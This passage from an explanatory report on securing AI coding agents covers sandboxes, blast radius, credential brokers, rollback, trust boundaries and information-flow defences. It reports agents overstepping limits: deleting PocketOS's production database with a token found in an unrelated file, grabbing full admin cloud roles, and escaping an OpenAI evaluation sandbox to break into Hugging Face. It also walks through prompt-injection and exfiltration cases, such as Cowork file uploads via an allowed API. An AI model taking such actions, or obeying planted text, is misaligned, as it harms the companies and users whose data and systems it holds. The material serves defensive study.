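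YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a program tries to read a sensitive file, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file. The user can save the answer as a rule that applies to every later command that tries to open the file.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It treated the changes in the remaining three as normal, but the user still had the chance to review them. In one of these three, a deployment script had deleted the source folder, and Claude detected the deletion but treated it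 as part of the deployment.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often (99% and 98%). Codex, with its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 prompts and completed every task, so YoloFS isn't the only way to reduce interruptions.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would review the final list carefully. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a real session may change hundreds of files. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't take back a message the agent has sent or restore a database on another computer.

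### What asking catches and a sandbox can't

A sandbox cannot detect when an agent misuses access that its task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and delete others that were running training jobs. Auto mode stopped both actions. A sandbox that let the agent manage these cloud systems would have allowed both.

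Asking may also make agents more restrained, although the evidence comes from only one framework that asks before continuing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found overeager actions in 0.2–4.5% of that framework's runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% in three more permissive frameworks.

### How the methods combine

The sandbox should come first because it can block harmful actions that the task never legitimately requires. An agent repairing auth.ts, for example, has no need to read SSH keys or contact unknown servers. The sandbox also protects against attacks that a reviewer judging intentions is likely to miss, such as the phishing exercise in which an employee unknowingly gave the agent an attacker's instructions. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

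An automatic reviewer is most useful for actions the sandbox has to permit, such as publishing code or changing a shared service. It works much better when the user states whose files, jobs or branches the agent may touch. If the agent never needs access to other people's jobs, giving it a login that can't cancel them is safer still.

The user then has fewer decisions to make and can concentrate on the plan, the few irreversible actions and the finished changes. The final review is especially important for source code, because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Neither auto mode nor the sandbox would catch a backdoor in auth.ts.

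## How much damage can one failure do, and how is that limited?

Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and better training make harmful actions less likely, but how much damage one does if it still happens depends mainly on what the agent can access.

### Chance and damage

In Anthropic's account, described earlier, better training makes failures rarer while wider access makes them more damaging. Companies also have a stronger reason to widen an agent's access when it fails less often and can do a whole person's work, because restricting it would mean losing more useful work. The total risk can therefore rise while the agent becomes more reliable. If training halved the failure rate but new access tripled the harm from each failure, the expected loss would rise by half.

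Anthropic considers a model's abilities as well as its access when judging its blast radius. In April 2026, it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too large. Companies that run agents are safer assuming that an agent will find every route open to it.

The chance of a failure also depends on the agent software, not just the model's training. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with five models each on 10,000 harmless requests. The agents took overeager actions in 19.51% of runs, ranging from 4.80% for the best combination of agent and model to 57.20% for the worst. The choice of agent software explained 56% of this variation and the choice of model 21%. These rates are much higher than in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around temptations and steered the runs towards those that most often caused trouble.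 Many of the actions would also do little damage, so the figures don't show how often serious failures happen.

### How to find the blast radius

The calculation starts with a list of everything the agent can read, change or contact directly. For each credential on the list, the next step is to add whatever that credential opens. An SSH key may open a server, and the server may hold a database password, which opens the database. The list is complete when another round adds nothing new. If A₀ is what the agent can reach directly, and C(A) is everything that the credentials in A open over the available network connections, then each round computes

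Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ C(Aₙ)

until the set stops growing. The blast radius is the worst harm that the agent could do with anything in the final set.

Any credential the agent can use belongs on the list, even if the agent can't read it or nobody meant the agent to have it. The list can also grow during a session. In one of Qu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked only for a script to move data to a new database design. In all four combinations of agent and model they show, the agent opened a settings file containing the login for the production database, the live one customers depend on, and copied the login into the script. Anyone who later received the script would also have received the login.

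The table shows the blast radius of an agent's commands under four setups on a hypothetical laptop. The laptop holds a project folder, tax records, an SSH key for a company server, a token that controls the company's production database, and a password for publishing the company's packages on npm. In the second setup, commands can read the whole disk but write only to the project folder, which resembles the default file rules in Claude Code's sandbox. The third also blocks all network connections except those to the npm registry. The fourth hides the credentials, and a broker pushes finished code to a single branch, a separate line of changes within the project.

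| Setup | What the agent can damage on the laptop | What it can reach elsewhere | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | All the developer's files | The server, the database, the npm account and any website | The company loses its database |
| File limits only | The project folder | The same as with no sandbox | The company loses its database |
| File and network limits | The project folder | The npm account | Customers install a malicious package |
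| Both limits, with secrets outside | The project folder | One branch of the project | Someone accepts and runs harmful code |

File limits stop the agent from deleting the tax records but don't protect the database, which the agent can reach by reading the token and sending a request. Network limits block that request but don't protect the npm account, because the registry is an allowed host and the agent can still read the account's password. Data can also leak out through an allowed host.

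The fourth setup allows the least damage, but it depends on someone knowing where the secrets are. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert describes a Claude Code setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading named credential files and removes chosen secrets from their environment variables. Those commands can still read a token in a file that nobody named. The limits in the table apply only to sandboxed commands. The first row still applies to anything that runs outside the sandbox, such as hooks, local MCP servers or a changed build script.

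### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company gives its agents 50,000 tasks a year and one task in 10,000 ends in a serious failure. All the figures here are invented. The expected yearly loss is

tasks × failure rate × average loss per failure

which gives these results:

| Situation | Failures a year | Loss per failure | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 5 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
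| Wide access, half the failure rate | 2.5 | $2,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Narrow access | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Halving the failure rate saves $5 million, while cutting the agents' reach saves $9.99 million. The company would have to lower the failure rate to one in ten million to save as much through reliability alone. It would also struggle to confirm that rate, because at 50,000 tasks a year it would expect one failure every 200 years.

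The example overstates the benefit of narrow access because it assumes that every failure does the worst possible damage. Suppose instead that only one failure in 100 costs $2,000,000 and the rest cost $2,000. The expected loss with wide access is then about $110,000 a year. Halving the failure rate saves about $55,000, and narrowing access saves about $100,000. Narrowing access saves more as long as more than about one failure in 1,000 does the worst damage.

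A small company may not survive a single loss of $2,000,000, so it has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid one. The averages also leave out the useful work lost when narrow access makes agents fail at some tasks or take longer. In this example, a company would have to lose a lot of that work before wide access was the better choice, but the answer could change if the gap between the two losses were smaller.

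### Credential brokers

Claude Code on the web, which runs each session on a remote server, has a credential broker for git, the program that records a project's history and sends changes to GitHub. In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic describes how it handles a push, the command that uploads new changes:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, contacts Anthropic's proxy and logs in with a special credential that has limited rights.
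2. The proxy checks this credential and the contents of the request, including the repository and the branch. The agent may push only to the branch set for the session.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the session's virtual machine. Hostile code in the session therefore can't copy the GitHub token and use it against the user's other projects. It can still push harmful code to the permitted branch, so someone has to review the branch before merging it. If a project automatically builds and runs every new branch with access to the project's own secrets, those secrets are also at risk.

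The checks in the second step matter as much as hiding the token. If a broker attached the token to any request, the agent could do everything the token allows without seeing it. The SSH agent that Docker Sandboxes share by default has this weakness.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Where an agent does need a token, its owner can limit what the token gives access to and how long it stays valid. Mistral's coding agent acts on GitHub with a token governed by both the user's own permissions and those granted to Mistral's app. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the narrower of the two applies, so the agent can't do more in a repository than the user could.

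Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session its own token with reduced rights, which it can cancel without affecting the user's login. PORTICO, a research system described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, goes further and withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. In the auth.ts example, the agent would lose access to the package registry after the installation, before any test ran.

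A short token lifetime mainly helps when someone steals a token or leaves it on a disk, since the token soon stops working. It does little while the token is valid, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. A narrow scope that doesn't allow deletion protects the database even during that time.

### Mount modes and disposable sessions

A mount makes a folder from the host available inside a sandbox, and its mode determines what programs can do there. Cowork's read-only mode suits files the agent only needs to read. Its no-delete mode lets an agent edit files but not remove them, which prevents one common accident. The contents can still be lost, because an agent that can edit a file can replace everything in it. The same principle applies to databases. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also write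 to the live one.

Links can let an agent affect files outside a mounted folder. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so one inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. Anthropic therefore advises finding the real location before checking whether the path is allowed. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and Docker warns that its file rules don't catch hard links. If a file in a directly shared project folder also has a name elsewhere on the computer, any changes the agent makes to it will appear there too.

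Disposable sessions stop damage from carrying over to the next task. In Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, each virtual machine exists for one task and delivers its results as a new branch. Any malicious program the agent installed disappears with the machine. A Docker sandbox, in contrast, keeps its files across restarts until the user deletes it. Even a disposable session doesn't protect anything stored elsewhere. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can survive in an agent's long-term memory or a project's instruction file, where the agent rereads them each time it starts.

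### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved state of the sandbox, and restoring it is called rollback. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies the database idea of a transaction, a set of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The prototype runs harmless read-only commands directly and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. For any other command, it copies the project folder, runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. If the code signals an error, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

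The prototype restored the earlier state in all 20 attempts in which a command failed. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because of the time spent copying a 250 MB folder. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those timings imply about 39%.

The bigger problem is that the prototype uses the exit code to decide whether to undo a command. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds, so the prototype would keep the deletion and throw away the copy that could undo it. Only the list of destructive commands might prevent this, and such lists are easy to get around. The test therefore shows recovery from commands that fail partway, such as an installation, but provides little evidence about commands that do harm without failing.

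*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that try several solutions and go back when one fails. It keeps earlier snapshots, so an agent can return to a state from several steps before. To save the files, it freezes the layer that holds the latest changes and adds an empty layer on top for new ones. To roll back, it switches to an older set of layers. It also saves a frozen copy of the running program, because a program with files from an abandoned attempt still in memory would act on false information.

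This is fast because one step changes, on average, only about 0.005% of the files and 12.2% of the program's memory. Saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds, which didn't delay the agent because it was already waiting for the model's response. Rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already removed the frozen program from memory. On the same tasks, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a state and 425 to restore it, and CubeSandbox, another sandbox built on virtual machines, took 840 and 644.

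At these speeds, a sandbox can take a snapshot after every step, so undoing a mistake loses little good work. But somebody still has to notice the mistake. Dong and colleagues measured how efficiently agents searched for solutions, and didn't test whether agents or users recognise harmful changes in time. DeltaBox saves only the files in the task's repository, so it can't restore a file that the agent damaged elsewhere in the virtual machine.

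### What rollback can't undo

Both systems restore only what is inside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat a package download after a rollback, but a change to a remote database stays in place unless the database service helps reverse it. The service could group changes into its own transaction, or the sandbox could hold outgoing requests until someone confirms the work.

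Another option is a compensating action, a new request that reverses the effect of an old one. If an agent has rented a cloud server, the sandbox could send the provider a request to shut it down. Yan suggests that future sandboxes should have a reverse for every outside request they permit. That would be a lot of work for a large service, and some requests have no reverse. A company can replace a stolen key, but it can't make stolen data secret again, unsend an email, or restore a remote database that has no copy. Protection against such harms has to come from limiting access beforehand or from someone else's backup.

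### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

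To do this, the agent looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the agent's request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and its backups seemed to disappear with it. The most recent other backup was three months old.

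When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also listed safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But Crane confirms that both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules contained such safeguards, so written rules did not prevent the deletion.

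The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were missing from the database, but the payment service was still billing them. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. At that point, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's founder said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began work, TechRound reports.

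Railway replied in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like a request from any other program. On Railway's website, users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and now also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab says the backups had only appeared to be gone, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters.

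Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the customer's account. Abdelwahab says customers could also create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. They agree that the token the agent found had much more authority than the job required. When some critics accused Crane of giving the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. But any token the agent can find is part of its access and counts toward the blast radius.

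### Which limit would have mattered?

A sandbox that restricted only writing to files would have made no difference. The agent read a token and sent a request to another company's server, and neither step changes a file on the developer's computer. This is the second row of the laptop table, in which file limits leave the database as exposed as before. The other limits would have had different effects:

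| Limit | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Hiding known credential files | None, unless someone had listed the unrelated file that held the token |
| Allowing only listed hosts | Prevents it if Railway isn't on the list |
| A token for staging only | Prevents it if staging and production have separate volumes |
| A broker that only changes domains | Prevents it if no other token is within reach |
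| A snapshot of the agent's sandbox | None, because the database was on Railway's servers |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | The agent can still request it, but PocketOS can undo it at once |
| A backup under separate control | The database still goes offline, but the data survives |

The task involved a staging environment on Railway, so the user might well have allowed that host through the network limit, and the token would still have worked. Restricting the token or putting it behind a broker is more dependable, because either limit holds even when the agent has a legitimate reason to contact Railway. The delay and the separate backup are worth having in any case, because they work even if every limit on the agent fails.

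PocketOS recovered its data because its provider had kept a copy. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar accident in July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data.

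## Where do the trust boundaries lie?

The boundary that failed at PocketOS was between the agent's task and the authority it found while working. Isolating the agent's computer sets a different boundary. Text, files and authority also cross several others, many of them through openings that a sandbox must leave for the agent to be useful.

| Boundary | What crosses it | How trust can fail |
|---|---|---|
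| User and agent | Requests that carry the user's authority | The user passes on text that someone else wrote |
| Project content and instructions | Code, documents, test output, settings | A contributor's text or settings take effect as if the user had chosen them |
| Agent and tools | Requests going out, results coming back | A sound tool returns a stranger's text, or an update gives the tool new powers |
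| Workspace and outside programs | Files | A program outside the sandbox acts on what the agent wrote |
| One session and the next | Memory, summaries, instruction files | The agent reloads planted text each time it starts |
| Agent and sub-agent | Instructions and reports | A report gets more trust than the material behind it |

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to misuse its legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers had special permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let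 it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct until the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had two authorities, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to other folders and the list of sensitive names would have grown with every new file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

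A coding agent is a harder case than Tymshare's compiler. It acts with the developer's authority while reading text from the developer, the project's contributors, package authors and strangers on the web. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so each could have carried its own authority. As Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. All four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, as if an operating system let every program write to the same memory.

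Software outside the model therefore has to keep permissions separate. A credential broker that can push to only one branch does this for one kind of request, because nothing the agent reads can turn permission to push into permission to delete a database.

### When the user passes on someone else's text

Most designs treat the user's request as trusted, but someone else may have written it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in a prompt written by a researcher, and Claude Code sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The design fault was that the model's defences relied on the user's apparent intent, which the pasted prompt seemed to prove. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, so a more capable model would not obviously fix this. The limits on network and file access described earlier work regardless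 of who wrote the request.

The prompt then nearly crossed another boundary when Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack for discussion. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the text.

An agent may also be able to do more than an honest request authorises. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and price may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends working out the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. At PocketOS, that action was deleting the production database.

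### Settings that took effect too early

A project folder can contain settings for the agent as well as code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code involving the trust boundary around the project folder. In the most direct case, when a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code read its settings while starting up. Those settings could define a hook, a command that runs automatically. The hook ran before Claude Code prompted the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder.

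The fault lay in the order of the steps, and Anthropic fixed this by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running any project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* confirms that the US national vulnerability database lists two patched Claude Code flaws of this kind, with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10. One could let project code run before the user accepted the trust prompt, and the other could leak data, including keys for Anthropic's service.

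Better training could not have prevented the hook from running, because the model played no part in it. The fix also depends heavily on the user's answer, since a developer who accepts a folder without checking its settings gives its hooks the same access as before. However, the prompt to accept a folder appears much less often than requests to run commands.

Ordinary project text needs a different remedy because the agent has to read it to do its job. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a bug fix, and a file in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI calls written instructions a weak defence here and relies on rules in the code-hosting service. The agent can propose a change but can't merge it, and the service blocks changes that weaken the tests.

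### An allowlist entry grants everything behind it

Claude Cowork ran its agent in a virtual machine that could connect only to a short list of domains. The list had to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude and which also lets any account holder upload files. In a case reported by outside researchers, a malicious file in the user's workspace led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

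Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now considers an entry a grant of ability, because the agent can use every function that the domain offers. If H is the set of allowed hosts and F(h) is everything that host h will do in response to requests the agent can send, then the allowlist grants

⋃ F(h), for all h in H

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of safety, because one host that stores files for anyone can pose more risk than a hundred that serve fixed pages. The agent's own credentials don't limit what it can do on an allowed host either, because an attacker can supply others, as in the Cowork case.

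Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that inspects requests to its API and passes only those with the session's own token. This narrowed the permission from contacting Anthropic to contacting Anthropic as that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

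Other companies have made similar mistakes. According to Willison, the default allowlist in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a site where anyone can collect incoming requests. Salesforce's list of trusted sources still contained an expired domain, which security researchers registered. An allowlist entry applies to whoever controls the domain now, even if the company approved it under a different owner. OpenAI's test environment also permitted connections to the package service that became a way out.

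An agent that is only allowed to read from a site can still leak data to it, because a web address can contain data and the server can store it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every request as a possible leak. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

Even a much stricter design can let secrets leak through an allowed host. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, built a broker that checks the actual file, program or host behind each request, in the spirit of Hardy's capabilities. Of 74 attacks, 56 succeeded against an allowlist combined with a typical command sandbox, and only 2 succeeded against the broker. Those two hid a secret in traffic to an allowed host. Commey also wrote the attacks, so these numbers don't estimate real-world risk. The broker completed only four of seven ordinary workflows.

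### Tools that change after approval

A tool connected to an agent can be dangerous because of its own code or because of what it returns. Inspecting the code and pinning its version addresses only the first risk. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver text written by a stranger to the model. Anthropic therefore favours scanning results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. If planted text does cause a theft, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

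Approval can also go out of date. A user can inspect a local tool and keep the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connector to change data, and recommends blocking new functions until someone responsible has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads private records and another that sends messages can together be used to steal data.

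### What outlasts the session

Files written inside a sandbox can take effect outside it when a trusted program later uses them, so Codex and Claude Code keep some folders read-only. Planted text can also stay in the agent's memory after a session ends. Anthropic expects agents to increasingly need classifiers to check this material at start-up. OpenAI recommends keeping stored context separate between tasks and users, and never letting it redirect a sensitive action without a further check.

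The same can happen within a long session, even without an attacker. When an agent fills its context, it writes a summary and continues from that. Willison highlights a report in which OpenAI caught models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves. An agent's own summary is therefore not automatically a trusted instruction.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple rule for spotting dangerous combinations of access. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Text that an attacker has planted in the untrusted content can make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of these three conditions blocks this route, however persuasive the text is.

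Willison prefers this to filters that detect attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. Models have become far more resistant since then, but the 720 failed attempts described earlier don't show how well they would resist attackers who adapt to them.

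A typical coding session has all three elements. The agent can read private source code and often keys, it reads packages and bug reports written by strangers, and it can use the network. Outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, limits outbound requests. Planted text can still distort answers in this mode, and OpenAI's security chief describes the mode as a trade-off for people at elevated risk. Cutting off the network would hinder work on auth.ts only a little once the packages are installed, but it would prevent an agent from deploying software or consulting live documentation.

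### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, so an agent could satisfy it and still delete a database on an attacker's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
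- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. For a coding agent, each way of following the rule without supervision rules out some ordinary work:

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted inputs | Change internal systems, using material from known authors | Unvetted packages, outside bug reports, most web pages |
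| B, sensitive access | Work on public code with test data | Private projects and faults in live systems |
| C, changes and communication | Read code and suggest a fix | Installing packages, editing files, publishing the result |

Meta's own example of a coding agent removes A by filtering out data that doesn't come from approved authors. The agent works on production systems, and people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. A session can also change configuration partway through. It might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

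Willison objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted text can cause harmful changes even if the agent has no access to anything private. The forged signing key described earlier is an example, since an agent needs no secrets to put a backdoor into source code. Under a strict reading of C, any agent that edits files can change state, so nearly every session on a private project with outside packages would need supervision. Approval fatigue makes such constant supervision unreliable.

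Applying both rules to known failures shows what they cover:

| Failure | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code ran project settings too early | Doesn't apply, because the model wasn't involved | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| An employee pasted a phishing prompt | Applies only if the user's message counts as untrusted | Applies only if the user's message counts as untrusted |
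| Files left Cowork through Anthropic's API | Applies if a permitted domain counts as outside communication | Applies if a permitted domain counts as external communication |
| An agent deleted PocketOS's database | Doesn't apply, because nobody stole data | Permits the agent's access, since no untrusted input is known |

Both rules work best as checks on a design before anyone uses it. Their results depend on labelling each input and connection correctly. The Cowork designers, for example, would have had to count their own company's API as an outside connection. Meta says its Rule of Two supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, the rule would not have helped at PocketOS, but a token with narrower permissions would have.

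### Following the data

Willison's and Meta's rules depend on what an agent could access during a session, whereas information-flow designs track which data influence each action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and can only return values, so text planted in that content can change a value but can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values before each tool call.

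CaMeL, which Willison credits to Google DeepMind in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), gives up some flexibility. The program has to account in advance for what the agent will find, whereas someone fixing an unfamiliar bug usually decides on the next step after reading the last error. CaMeL's checks can also block useful work. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on the checks halved CaMeL's success on a set of banking tasks. They also found ways for information to escape the tracking, including through ordinary code around the interpreter.

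FLOWSH applies information-flow control to shell commands. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read them. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read anything based on both. As a command opens files and contacts servers, its label becomes more restrictive. In the main experiments, it could send a request if

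everything it had read was trusted, or the destination was an authorised reader

This applies the trifecta test to each request, so an agent that could read a private file but hasn't can still browse the web. FLOWSH also stores the labels with the files, so untrusted text stays untrusted in the next session. It holds back file changes until the command ends, and an agent that has read untrusted text needs approval to change protected files such as git hooks.

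Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each three times. They compared it with sandboxes of varying strictness, including a standard one based on Claude Code's settings. In the attack tests, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model had read planted text. The table gives the results when nobody was available to approve exceptions.

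| Setup | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The strict sandbox made the file system read-only, so its 2.2% reflects an extreme policy rather than sandboxing in general. Agents completed more tasks in the standard sandbox than with FLOWSH, and the standard sandbox stopped most attacks. With so few attacks, the difference between 3 of 39 and 0 of 40 could be due to chance, although FLOWSH's rule is designed to block this kind of leak every time.

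Avoiding the trifecta also kept FLOWSH from completing many office task runs without approvals. It completed all 24 runs of tasks whose inputs were all trusted or all public, but only 6 of 27 runs of tasks that needed both untrusted and private data. With an ideal approver, who made none of the mistakes real users would make, it completed 21 of those 27. FLOWSH then needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the lax sandbox, and 0.4 compared with 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

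The protection also depends on the labels. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted, so hostile code from a package could read a private but trusted file and send it anywhere, provided the agent had read nothing untrusted. Labelling every package as untrusted would close this gap, but many ordinary installations would then cause more approval requests.

### When one agent instructs another

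A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. But Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the report more than the original material because the report came from "us". The sub-agent then becomes a confused deputy, and an attacker's text in its report gets the trust meant for the sub-agent.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this can happen even when CaMeL protects each agent. In their test, one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinator treated text from the database as data, but included it in its instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole message as a request from its user. The messaging agent followed the instructions planted in the text and sent private data to an outsider. Each agent had applied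 its own rules correctly, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the coordinator passed it on.

The repair gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the labels travel with the data. Five models each faced 949 attacked tasks per setup. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. Labels lost between agents rarely led to a successful attack in this test, but they accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents.

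On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The repair, which keeps instructions and data separate between agents, lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points from CaMeL and 0.85 from the repair. A system that already uses CaMeL therefore loses little more by adding the repair.

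## What happened when OpenAI's evaluation sandbox failed in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both limits through an internal service that supplied all their sandboxes with software packages.

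### The intended design

OpenAI measures a new model's hacking skills before release to decide which safeguards it needs. ExploitGym, the set of exercises described earlier, is one of these tests. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to see the most a model could do. That left the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else.

Each run had its own container, in which the agent could use a shell, run Python and install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. It blocked containers from contacting public package registries directly and ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, to fetch packages from the internet and store them for the containers. In some research tasks, the agent could also view web pages through a separate cache.

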